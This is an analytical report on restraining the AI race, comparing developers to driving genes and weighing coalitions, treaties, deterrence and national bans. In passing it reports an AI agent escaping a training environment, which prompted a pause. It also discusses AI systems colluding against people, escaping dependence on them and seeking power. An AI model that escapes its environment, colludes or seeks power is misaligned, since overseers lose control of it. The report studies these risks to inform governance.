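Boudry and Friederich also deny that competition always erodes safety. Flying became safer while airlines competed, partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power became safer too, although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would lower standards. Boudry and Friederich say this holds only if consumers, regulators and liability laws reward safety.

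Airline passengers risk their own lives and choose the airline, so they can punish a careless one by flying with another. A nuclear accident also harms people who never bought the electricity, so someone else has to act for them. AI racing resembles nuclear power in this respect, since most of the people at risk do not choose which developer to pay. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI may be harder to regulate than aviation or nuclear power because it has so many uses that regulators cannot list all the ways it might fail, and because its makers do not fully understand how it works.

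Other biological comparisons are further from racing. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the evolution of cells, animals and societies for ideas about how groups of AI agents could keep learning. Writers on AI safety have likened meiosis to a system of government, but their concern was how training might go wrong inside a single model. The comparison between racing and the parliament of genes is original to this report.

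### Who bears the cost without sharing the gain?

Leigh's suppressors arise among genes that share the harm a cheating gene does but none of its gain. A party affected by an AI race is in the same position if it bears the risk from cut safety and gains nothing from the added speed. Only gains from the speed count here, not the benefits of AI in general. A patient who needs a new drug gains from racing only if the drug arrives sooner, though that could matter a great deal to the patient.

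| Party | What it gets from racing | Nearest counterpart in a genome |
|---|---|---|
| Trailing developers | A chance to overtake if they race too | The allele that competes with the driver |
| Chip and cloud suppliers | More sales to every developer | A gene that the driver's machinery also carries along |
| Investors | Profit if their developer pulls ahead | A gene right beside the driver |
| Governments that host leading developers | Economic and military advantage | A gene partly linked to the driver |
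| Governments without leading developers | Little, apart from earlier access | An unlinked gene |
| Workers | Usually little, unless they work for a developer | Mostly an unlinked gene |
| The public | Earlier products | An unlinked gene |

Trailing developers have the most direct reason to want a reckless leader stopped. In the example, the careful developer's payoff rises from 1 to 5 if its rival becomes careful too. This resembles Veller's finding that genes at the driver's own locus gain most from suppressing it. But a trailing developer could also gain by racing, and a rule that held back only the leader would help it overtake. The fungal gene *Spok1* similarly blocks another spore killer and also kills spores itself. Trailing developers may become more numerous, since OpenAI's *AI policy window* predicts that models from around the world, including ones anyone can download, will increasingly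 approach today's best.

Chip makers and cloud companies have little stake in which developer wins, because they can sell to all of them. But they gain when developers spend more, as they probably do in a race. They are like the maize knobs that gain from the driving chromosome Ab10 without being linked to it. Their control over chips and data centres would make them useful enforcers, but enforcing restraint would mean giving up sales.

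An investor's position depends on what else the investor owns. Someone with a stake in only one developer gains when it pulls ahead. An investor who owned both developers in the example would get 10 if neither cut safety, 8 if one did and 6 if both did, so they would want both to be careful. This investor would still ignore the harm to the rest of the world, so they would pay no more for safety than the developers would together.

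Governments that host leading developers are the hardest to place. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Altman and president Brockman write that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. The citizens of these countries also share the risk. In the running example, a gene that strengthens the driver gains if its recombination fraction with the driver is below about 0.19 and loses if it is above. A host government may likewise speed up a race or slow it down, depending on how much of the gain it expects to keep. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Washington intervened twice in about five weeks in mid-2026 to restrict or delay access to the most advanced models. This shows that a host government can act quickly, but restricting who may use a model does not necessarily slow its development and could even protect a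 national lead.

Governments without leading developers gain less from a race, and some of them object to it. At the United Nations in September 2026, world leaders called for restraint in the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, but wanted practical solutions. These governments might stop resembling unlinked genes if they build up developers of their own. Their main weakness is that they cannot easily inspect or regulate a company on another continent, whereas an unlinked gene works in the same cells as the driver.

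Workers at the leading developers share in the gain through their pay, and often through stock, yet more than a thousand of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*. A stake in the gain evidently does not stop people from wanting restraint. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the automation of AI research. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they do not agree with each other, and they ask only for the ability to slow down, not for a pause. Workers elsewhere may lose their jobs to AI, but a carefully built system could replace them as easily as one built in a hurry. They therefore have more reason to support limits that slow automation than limits that only make it safer.

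The public as a whole comes closest to the position of an unlinked gene, though the match isn't perfect. Altman and Brockman argue that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. People can have most of these benefits without any cuts to safety, but it may be hard to keep the competition and remove the pressure to make those cuts.

The public also has the advantage of numbers, but this may count for less than it does in a genome. In Scott and West's models, if a cabal made up 1 per cent of the genome, the other genes would lose the advantage of their numbers if each were 99 times less likely to produce a suppressor than each cabal gene was to produce a distorter. Suppressors would then arise no more often than distorters. The gap in influence over AI between an ordinary citizen and an executive, a large investor or a senior official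 could easily be more than 99-fold.

### Limits offered by the racers

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that leading developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes two principles. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer must show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each limit. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. They suggest comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

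OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already argued for restraint. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes his view that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In November he proposed that laboratories adopt common limits and that each commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

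Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores, offered to work on shared measures, and warned that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches the model to solve scientific problems and write code, among other things. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while reinforcement learning made its models more capable. Drivers similarly evolve to escape suppressors that block only one version of them.

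An AI developer can offer to hold back in a way that a driving gene cannot. In Scott and West's models, a distorter that became milder than selection favoured would lose out to a stronger version. People can see where a race is heading and propose to stop it together, and the two-developer example shows why they might mean it. There is also some evidence that they do. In June, Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way of pausing development. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, "at a real competitive cost".

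The racers still decide what to offer, and in the example they would offer too little. The details of a limit can also favour some racers over others. A cap on capability binds the leader first and gives everyone else time to catch up, while expensive safety tests may keep smaller companies out. Outsiders therefore have reason to examine the terms closely. In April 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, praised some of OpenAI's earlier policy ideas but also pointed to its executives' support for Leading the Future, a political committee that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) names Brockman as the committee's biggest donor. The November proposal may still be sincere, since a company can want one kind of rule and oppose another.

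The more serious weakness is that nothing in the proposal would stop a developer from breaking a limit. In the example, a developer whose rival keeps to an agreement gets 7 by cheating and 5 by complying. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to violators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed bringing in outsiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists Amodei's principles for legislation, which include audits, evaluators who work inside the companies with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

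### Votes against data centres

In a series of local ballots on 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

These voters come closer to passing the test than the developers do. They bear the burdens of a data centre, and most of them get little from it, although a project may bring tax revenue and some jobs. But they objected to burdens that don't come from racing. A careful developer's data centre uses as much water as a reckless developer's data centre of the same size, so the votes don't reward safety.

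The difference resembles the one between Scott and West's suppressors, which protect their own carriers from a harm, and Veller's unlinked suppressors, which gain only through slightly fitter offspring. A town that refuses a data centre avoids noise and higher bills, but a town that tried to make AI development safer would get only a tiny share of a benefit spread over the whole world. So it is not surprising that the people harmed have acted first on the local harms.

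The votes could still slow a race indirectly. If enough places refuse, computing becomes scarcer and more expensive for every developer that builds in the United States. Developers elsewhere, and those that had already built what they needed, would gain on them. The votes show that many people with small individual stakes can restrain a powerful industry when the law gives them a way to do it. Each town could use an existing ballot and did not need any other town to agree.

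### Where the comparison breaks

A suppressor allele can spread without coordination because, while it is rare, few copies of the competing allele share in the benefit. Restraining an AI race would help everyone, including people who did nothing to bring it about. Suppose a campaign costs 1,000 and would reduce the risk to each of a million people by an amount worth 10. The campaign is worth 10 million in total, but a person who paid for it alone would lose 990. People can solve this problem through taxes, unions, parties and treaties, but these take time to build, and the majority's size makes it harder to organise.

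Genes also share one body, so a driver cannot avoid a suppressor on another chromosome by leaving the organism. A developer that faces strict rules in one country can move to another, and rivals abroad can carry on without it. Shengjia Zhao, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, commented that the plan works only if governments carry it out internationally, and that doing it badly could make things worse. Developers share one planet with everyone else and could not escape the worst outcomes, which gives them a reason to want restraint. In the example, however, their share of the harm was not enough to stop them from racing.

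Sharing a body also matters because organisms compete, so a genome that controls its drivers can leave more descendants than one that does not. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe how competition between groups can favour those that steer their members out of a trap no member could escape alone. Countries compete too, but that competition is part of the AI race, and humanity as a whole has no rival whose success would favour better-governed versions of it.

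Mutation has no foresight, but people can plan and bargain, which helps both the majority and the developers. A majority can restrain a danger before it appears, and can pay a developer to stop. Developers can anticipate restraint, lobby against it and move their work out of reach. They can also offer outsiders a share of the gain through jobs, cheap services, taxes or stock. A driver cannot share its gain with an unlinked gene, whose position depends on where it lies in the genome. A contract can change a party's position in a race, so a government that began as a neutral judge could become a shareholder.

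Time is probably the most important difference. In the running example, hundreds of unlinked suppressors can fail before one becomes established, and that one then spreads slowly. The genome can tolerate this because the driver does limited harm in the meantime. An AI race might run only once. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* fear that AI research could speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems it produces, and by then there might be nothing left for restraint to restore. Even in biology, Gomulkiewicz and colleagues found that a driver can replace its rival before a suppressor becomes common.

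The species that biologists study are the ones that survived. If an unsuppressed driver wiped out a population, as in Hamilton's calculation for a driving Y, there would be no flies left to test. The suppressors found in nature therefore make suppression look more reliable than it would be in a single trial.

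## Would a coalition be a more trustworthy enforcer than one dominant power?

A coalition of affected countries would probably restrain an AI race more fairly than one dominant power would, but it would have more trouble acting. The countries with the best reasons to want restraint control few of the laboratories, chips and weapons needed to impose it, and the countries that do control them have reasons to race. Voting rules also matter, because a coalition in which every member has a veto is as easy to block as a single enforcer.

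### Motive and capacity

An unlinked suppressor gene benefits from restraint for reasons that other genes share, and it can also impose that restraint. In an AI race, the parties most like an unlinked gene also have shared reasons to want restraint, but they have little power over the developers. Middle powers are countries with some international influence but much less than the United States or China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match either country in AI on its own.

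| | Coalition of affected countries | One dominant power |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Members bear the risk and get little of the gain | Bears some of the risk but may want to win the race |
| Capacity | Low, unless members control chips or large markets | High |
| Speed | Slow | Fast |
| Resistance to capture | High, unless each member has a veto | Low, since a developer has to win over only one government |
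| If the enforcer itself cheats | The other members can respond | Nobody is strong enough to respond |

A coalition could have more enforcement power than the size of its members suggests. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty to do so. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A coalition that included Taiwan and the Netherlands could slow most developers by withholding supplies. That power will probably fade within a few years as the United States and China build their own supply chains.

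### How many members have to agree?

Wild flies resist Segregation Distorter through several suppressors on different chromosomes, and each can weaken the driver without help from the others. A coalition has this advantage only if its members can act separately. Suppose five countries, judging independently, watch a developer that has promised to stay within a limit. Each has an 80 per cent chance of spotting a real violation and a 10 per cent chance of accusing a developer that has kept its promise.

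| Rule | Chance of acting on a real violation | Chance of acting on a false alarm | Governments a cheat must win over to prevent action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One enforcer | 80% | 10% | 1 |
| Any one of five may act | 99.97% | 41% | 5 |
| Three of five must agree | 94% | 0.9% | 3 |
| All five must agree | 33% | 0.001% | 1 |

Majority voting does better than the single enforcer in every column. Unanimity catches far fewer violations than the single enforcer, is just as easy to block, and requires harsher penalties. In the earlier example of two developers, cutting safety raises a developer's payoff by 2, so the expected fine has to exceed 2 to deter this. A fine of 2.2 would be enough under majority voting, but under unanimity it would have to be more than 6.

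Letting any one country act catches almost every violation, but it also raises a false alarm in two cases out of five. A genome can tolerate this rule because a useless suppressor mutation usually disappears, whereas a country that wrongly attacked a data centre might start a war.

The advantage of voting depends on the members judging independently. If all five countries relied on the same intelligence reports, they would make the same mistakes, and a vote would be no better than one country's opinion.

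### Who will pay?

Countries can free-ride on each other's efforts just as citizens can. In the example of two developers, suppose that the rest of the world consists of 18 equal countries, which together lose 18 whenever one developer cuts safety, and that restraining the developer costs 3. A country that paid alone would spend 3 to avoid a loss of 1, but if all 18 shared the cost, each would pay about 0.17.

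The economist Mancur Olson made this problem famous in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that large groups usually fail to provide something that benefits every member, unless they can compel members to contribute or can reward only those who do. Small groups do better, especially if one member gains enough to make providing it alone worthwhile. In the example, a country that bore more than a sixth of the harm would restrain the developer by itself, and the others could contribute nothing.

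Olson's argument explains why a dominant power might volunteer as enforcer, and also why it may be the wrong one to trust. A country large enough to bear a sixth of the world's harm is likely to host a leading developer, and so to share in the gain.

### Two ways to pay for punishment

*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Karl Sigmund, Hannelore De Silva, Arne Traulsen and Christoph Hauert, 2010) compares two ways of paying for punishment. It uses evolutionary game theory to model how behaviour spreads when people copy whoever is doing better. People in the model can contribute to a joint project that benefits its other members, cheat by joining without contributing, or stay out and live on a modest fixed income. A peer punisher contributes and then pays to fine each cheat. A pool punisher pays into a fund before anyone has cheated, much as taxpayers pay for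 a police force.

If nobody cheats, peer punishers pay nothing, while pool punishers still pay their fee. Peer punishment therefore tends to win when punishers fine only people who fail to contribute to the project. Pool punishment wins and is stable if punishers also fine members who contribute to the project but not to the punishment. Members can see who hasn't paid into a fund even when nobody is cheating, whereas a reluctant peer punisher looks like any other honest member until someone cheats. Everyone is slightly poorer under pool punishment, however, because the fee never stops.

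For a coalition, this suggests compulsory dues, with penalties for members that don't pay. The model is a weaker guide to how a coalition might begin. In the model, punishment starts partly because people can leave a project full of cheats, but a country can't escape the effects of other countries' AI racing.

Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles modeled how punishing cheats could get started in *Coordinated punishment of defectors sustains cooperation and can proliferate when rare* (2010). In their model, punishers first signal that they are willing to punish, and go ahead only if enough others do the same. Punishers also lose less in total as more of them take part, because a cheat who faces a crowd can do little to resist.

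To see why this helps, suppose that one person punishing a cheat loses 12, two lose 6 between them and three lose 4 between them, and that each punisher gains 2 if the cheat reforms. Overall, one punisher would lose 10, two would lose 1 each and three would gain about 0.7 each. Nobody has to go first and bear the loss alone, so punishment can spread even when punishers are rare. A treaty that takes effect only after enough countries have signed it works in a similar way.

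### Models of AI races

The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Tom Lenaerts and colleagues applied evolutionary game theory to AI development in *To regulate or not* (2019). Two developers race for a large prize over many rounds. A careful developer always follows safety precautions, while a reckless one ignores them and moves s times as fast, but has a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. The length of the race is uncertain. In *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), ω is the chance that one more round is needed, so the average race lasts 1/(1 − ω) rounds, or 100 rounds if ω is 0.99.

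The model counts payoffs per round, so winning in half the time is worth twice as much. Let each of two careful developers who share the prize get 1. A careful developer that meets a reckless one gets nothing. The reckless one takes the whole prize s times as fast, and expects 2s(1 − p_r) after allowing for disaster. If both are reckless, each expects s(1 − p_r). Against a rival equally likely to be careful or reckless, caution therefore yields 1/2 on average and recklessness yields 3s(1 − p_r)/2. Caution does better if

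p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

Two reckless developers do better than two careful ones if

p_r < 1 − 1/s

Between these limits, both developers would gain if both were careful, but recklessness spreads anyway.

| Speed of a reckless developer (s) | Racing is better for both developers | Both would gain by caution, but they race | Caution spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Disaster risk below 33% | 33–78% | Above 78% |
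| 2 | Below 50% | 50–83% | Above 83% |
| 3 | Below 67% | 67–89% | Above 89% |

These conditions count only the developers' payoffs. With s at 1.5 and a 20 per cent risk of disaster, each reckless developer expects a payoff of 1.2 instead of 1, so racing looks like the better collective outcome. But the two developers together gain only 0.4 and cause at least 0.4 disasters on average. If a disaster harms outsiders by more than a careful developer's share of the prize, racing leaves the world as a whole worse off.

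The models also differ in who pays for enforcement. *To regulate or not* models regulation as a chance in each round that a reckless developer gets caught, and no one pays for the inspectors. If a developer that gets caught loses its winnings, as it does in a disaster, then with s at 1.5 and a 50 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of getting caught during the race would have to exceed about 56 per cent for caution to spread.

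In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), a careful developer can slow a reckless rival, but doing so also slows the careful developer. These sanctions can curb recklessness, but they can also hold back development when moving fast would have been better for the developers. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) avoids that problem by letting developers promise each other to be careful, with either the other developer or an institution punishing only those who break the promise. This resembles the limits that leading laboratories have proposed for themselves, but it doesn't protect outsiders from a developer that refuses to promise.

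*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players in a simplified race responded to what their opponent had just done, and were more inclined to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with language models in a game where being unsafe pays 1.4 more per round, whatever the rival does, and the only deterrent is a growing risk of a setback to the unsafe player. If developers behave like the players in the first experiment, a sanction that merely slows a developer could tempt it to cut more corners to catch up.

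The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races and neglecting the social context of AI development. This omission matters for comparing enforcers because the people who would suffer most from a disaster are not players in the race models above, so the models cannot show whether those people would make good enforcers.

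### The case for and against a single enforcer

A single power can act without first bargaining over how to share the burden. If most leading developers are on its territory, it can also inspect them under its own laws. These are strong advantages when a race might happen only once, because a fairer decision from a coalition would be less useful if it came a year too late.

A power able to stop every rival is also well placed to win the race. Nothing in a single-enforcer arrangement would stop it from becoming another *Spok1*, a suppressor that is also a killer. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. If so, an enforcer that began to race could soon become impossible to restrain.

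*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure other countries if it alone had powerful AI. Foreign governments might fear "trampling", the paper's term for using that advantage to threaten their survival. The paper considers remedies such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify model behaviour, building hardware that prevents some capabilities, and changing who may authorise certain uses. The United States would still control most of these restraints, and they would reassure other countries only as far as outsiders could check them. With such checks, the arrangement would no longer rest on one power's good intentions.

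Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reason for seeking sole leadership is self-defeating, because if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, other states have reason to attack before anyone gets it. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which states race only because they expect others to. On this view, a government would prefer mutual restraint to winning if it could verify that its rivals were holding back. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, likewise proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would work without trust.

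### Hendrycks's AI Leviathan

Hendrycks proposed an enforcer he called an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for a state with a monopoly on legitimate force. Despite the name, it is a coalition, in which many AI agents, with help from people, would band together to stop any one agent from seizing control. He took the idea from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that human groups, unlike capuchin monkeys, often unite against would-be tyrants, and that weapons help because they let weak individuals defeat strong ones.

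Hendrycks notes that this depends on no single agent being stronger than all the rest combined. The margin matters too. Suppose one agent, such as a country, has 25 per cent of the total strength and five others have 15 per cent each. Any two of the five can then restrain it. If the strongest agent has 40 per cent and six others have 10 per cent each, five of the six have to cooperate, so if two stayed out, the rest could not overpower it.

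As safeguards, Hendrycks proposes that developers build, early on, the technical means for AI systems with differing goals to cooperate openly, because unsafe designs are hard to change later. He also argues that the Leviathan must continue to depend on people, since AI systems that could manage without them might collude against them. He compares this with reef corals, which shelter algae and receive up to 90 per cent of the organic material that the algae make. But he concedes that people have little to offer advanced AI systems, and that competition would favour systems that escaped this dependence.

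He thinks a group of AI systems with different goals would plausibly be less risky than a single powerful one. That seems right if their goals do differ. Copies of one model, or models trained in similar ways, might share a flaw that makes their checks on each other fail together. The genes in the majority also have similar interests, but those interests lie in the organism's success. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that AI systems have a comparable stake in people's success.

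### A treaty run by the racers

MIRI's draft treaty would have the United States and China stop the race together, with other countries joining later. Signatories would have to report any training run above 10²² arithmetic operations, and the treaty would prohibit runs above 10²⁴. By 2025, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times that limit. Countries would move every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into monitored facilities. A technical body would inspect these facilities and could pause a training run that alarmed it. Members could use sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military force against a country or company that tried to build superintelligence anyway.

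*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an Executive Council, initially just the two powers, that would govern by unanimous consent. Keeping the Council small is meant to allow speed and flexibility. It avoids the paralysis of a large assembly, but it leaves enforcement to the countries that are racing. Any signatory could request a short-notice inspection, but the Council would have to approve it, so either power could apparently block inspections of its own facilities. Each could still use its own intelligence services to watch the other.

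MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) defends cooperation between rivals by comparing it with military alliances against a common danger. Britain and the United States fought alongside the Soviet Union against Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. The analogy works only if both governments believe that superintelligence threatens them as seriously as an invading army would. MIRI acknowledges that alliances last only as long as the threat does.

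There is little sign of that belief so far. The presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) reports that they agreed on nothing significant.

### A treaty that others could start

Another proposal is for middle powers to begin without either superpower. Their treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and of its population. The European Union and India together would just about meet both conditions. Members would stop selling AI hardware and software to outsiders and stop buying their AI services. They would respond to dangerous research with penalties agreed in advance, from stricter export controls to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence.

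The entry threshold deals with the problem that Boyd, Gintis and Bowles studied, since no country has to confront a superpower alone. The trade rules supply the kind of reward that Olson thought large groups needed, because only members would have access to each other's markets, and countries would gain more by joining as the membership grew. MIRI also argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could be effective without worldwide adoption.

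A coalition's weakness is that a superpower could bargain with its members one at a time. A country that depends on American weapons or software might get more from a private deal than from the coalition. Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers to help the United States win and to bargain for a share of the benefits. That may be sound advice for each country, but if many followed it, few would still be like unlinked genes, with little stake in the racer's success.

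### Deterrence between great powers

Great powers might also restrain each other by threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, no state would try to gain sole control of superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the deterrence argument into three steps: China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, China therefore threatens or carries out sabotage, and the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war. Even if each step is likely, the conclusion may not be. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the steps before it, all three would hold only about half the time.

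*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises several objections to deterrence by threat of sabotage. Deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and some may not. Sabotage may not do enough damage to stop a project, and it may escalate towards nuclear war. To stay competitive while policing its rivals, each side would also want AI systems that strongly favoured it, and such systems might be more inclined to seek power for themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that states would threaten sabotage in any case, and that the right stabilising measures could turn these threats into a workable system of deterrence.

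They may be right that the threats would come anyway. But a state that deters a rival has a narrower motive than restraining it on everyone else's behalf. Deterrence resembles suppression by the driver's direct rival. A state that feared only losing would have no reason to object if both sides cut safety equally, and the rest of the world would still bear most of the risk.

### A national ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would make one government the enforcer. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".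 The bill's definition of superintelligence includes systems that match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, so some existing models might qualify.

This enforcer would be strong and would answer to voters, who bear some of the risk, but its laws would apply only within its borders. In the example of two developers, suppose only A is American. A ban would leave A with a payoff of 1 and its foreign rival with 7. Harm to the rest of the world would fall from 36 to 18. If each reckless developer had an independent 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would fall from 36 per cent to 20.

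Restraint might still be worthwhile for the United States alone. A gains 3 in profit by cutting safety, whatever its rival does. If Americans together bore more than 3 of the 20 units of harm that A causes, they would be better off restraining A even while the rival raced. This calculation leaves out military advantage, which is what most opponents of unilateral restraint worry about. The bill also directs the government to seek agreements abroad and use export controls.

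Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of AI companies supported the bill, but that it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress and that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. Opposition within a single government was enough for developers to avoid such a law.

### What happened to the rules on autonomous weapons

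A large majority may not get its way when strong states resist, as in the Geneva talks on weapons that can choose and attack targets without human control. The talks ended on 21 November 2026, after 13 years. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Negotiators agreed to work out new rules within two years and left open whether the rules would be legally binding.

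The 128 countries in the talks decide by consensus. Even if each had only a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others, at least one would object 72 per cent of the time. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that any agreement was therefore likely to reflect a low common denominator. Brazil and six other countries proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, but the effort failed. Under a two-thirds rule, 100 of the 128 votes would have been enough to adopt a text, though not to make Russia or the United States obey it.

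In one respect, this is less discouraging for AI racing than it looks. States with advanced weapons expect to benefit from them and to use them on others, whereas an uncontrollable superintelligence would also threaten the state that built it. Strong states therefore have more reason to accept limits on superintelligence than on such weapons. But the talks may have been an easier test than an AI race would be, because they could take 13 years.

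Some observers suggest starting a new process outside the consensus system, as countries that wanted to ban landmines did in the 1990s. More than 160 countries have joined the resulting treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never have. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, moved to leave it. Such a treaty can achieve a good deal, but its members may leave if they come to fear a neighbour that never signed.

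### Enforcers that answer to those who bear the costs

An arrangement can combine a strong enforcer with a broad coalition. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. She found that in the arrangements that lasted, the people who monitored the rules were usually the users themselves or were accountable to them, and penalties started small and grew with repeated offences. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies Ostrom's principles to the governance of AI.

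Accountable monitors would suit an AI race better than gradual penalties. Suppose a developer gains 2 each time it cuts back on safety, and the fines for successive offences are 1, 3 and 9. The developer profits from the first offence, breaks even after the second and loses overall only after the third. That leniency is sensible for a fisherman who may have misread a rule, but not if one offence could decide the race.

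Zainab Alalawi, Paolo Bova and colleagues, including Han, included regulators in an evolutionary model in *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024). Regulators in the model may neglect their job because regulating is costly to them. Effective regulation evolved when it was not too costly and users could judge regulators' performance and use that to decide whether to trust AI products. The finding supports making enforcers accountable, but people who never use a developer's products can't put pressure on an enforcer by refusing to use them. They would need another way to influence it, such as votes on its budget or leadership.

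A treaty body could also draw its inspectors by lot from many countries and rotate them often, much as recombination shuffles genes. This might help because a developer would have little time to win any of them over.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has a rule that would fix the main defect in MIRI's draft. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, so the suspect cannot veto it. A similar rule for AI would let a country without AI developers start an inspection that a superpower could not block alone, and a well-equipped technical body would carry it out. The United States, Russia and China all accepted the rule for chemical weapons. No member is known to have used it, even when governments have publicly accused one another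 of breaking the convention.
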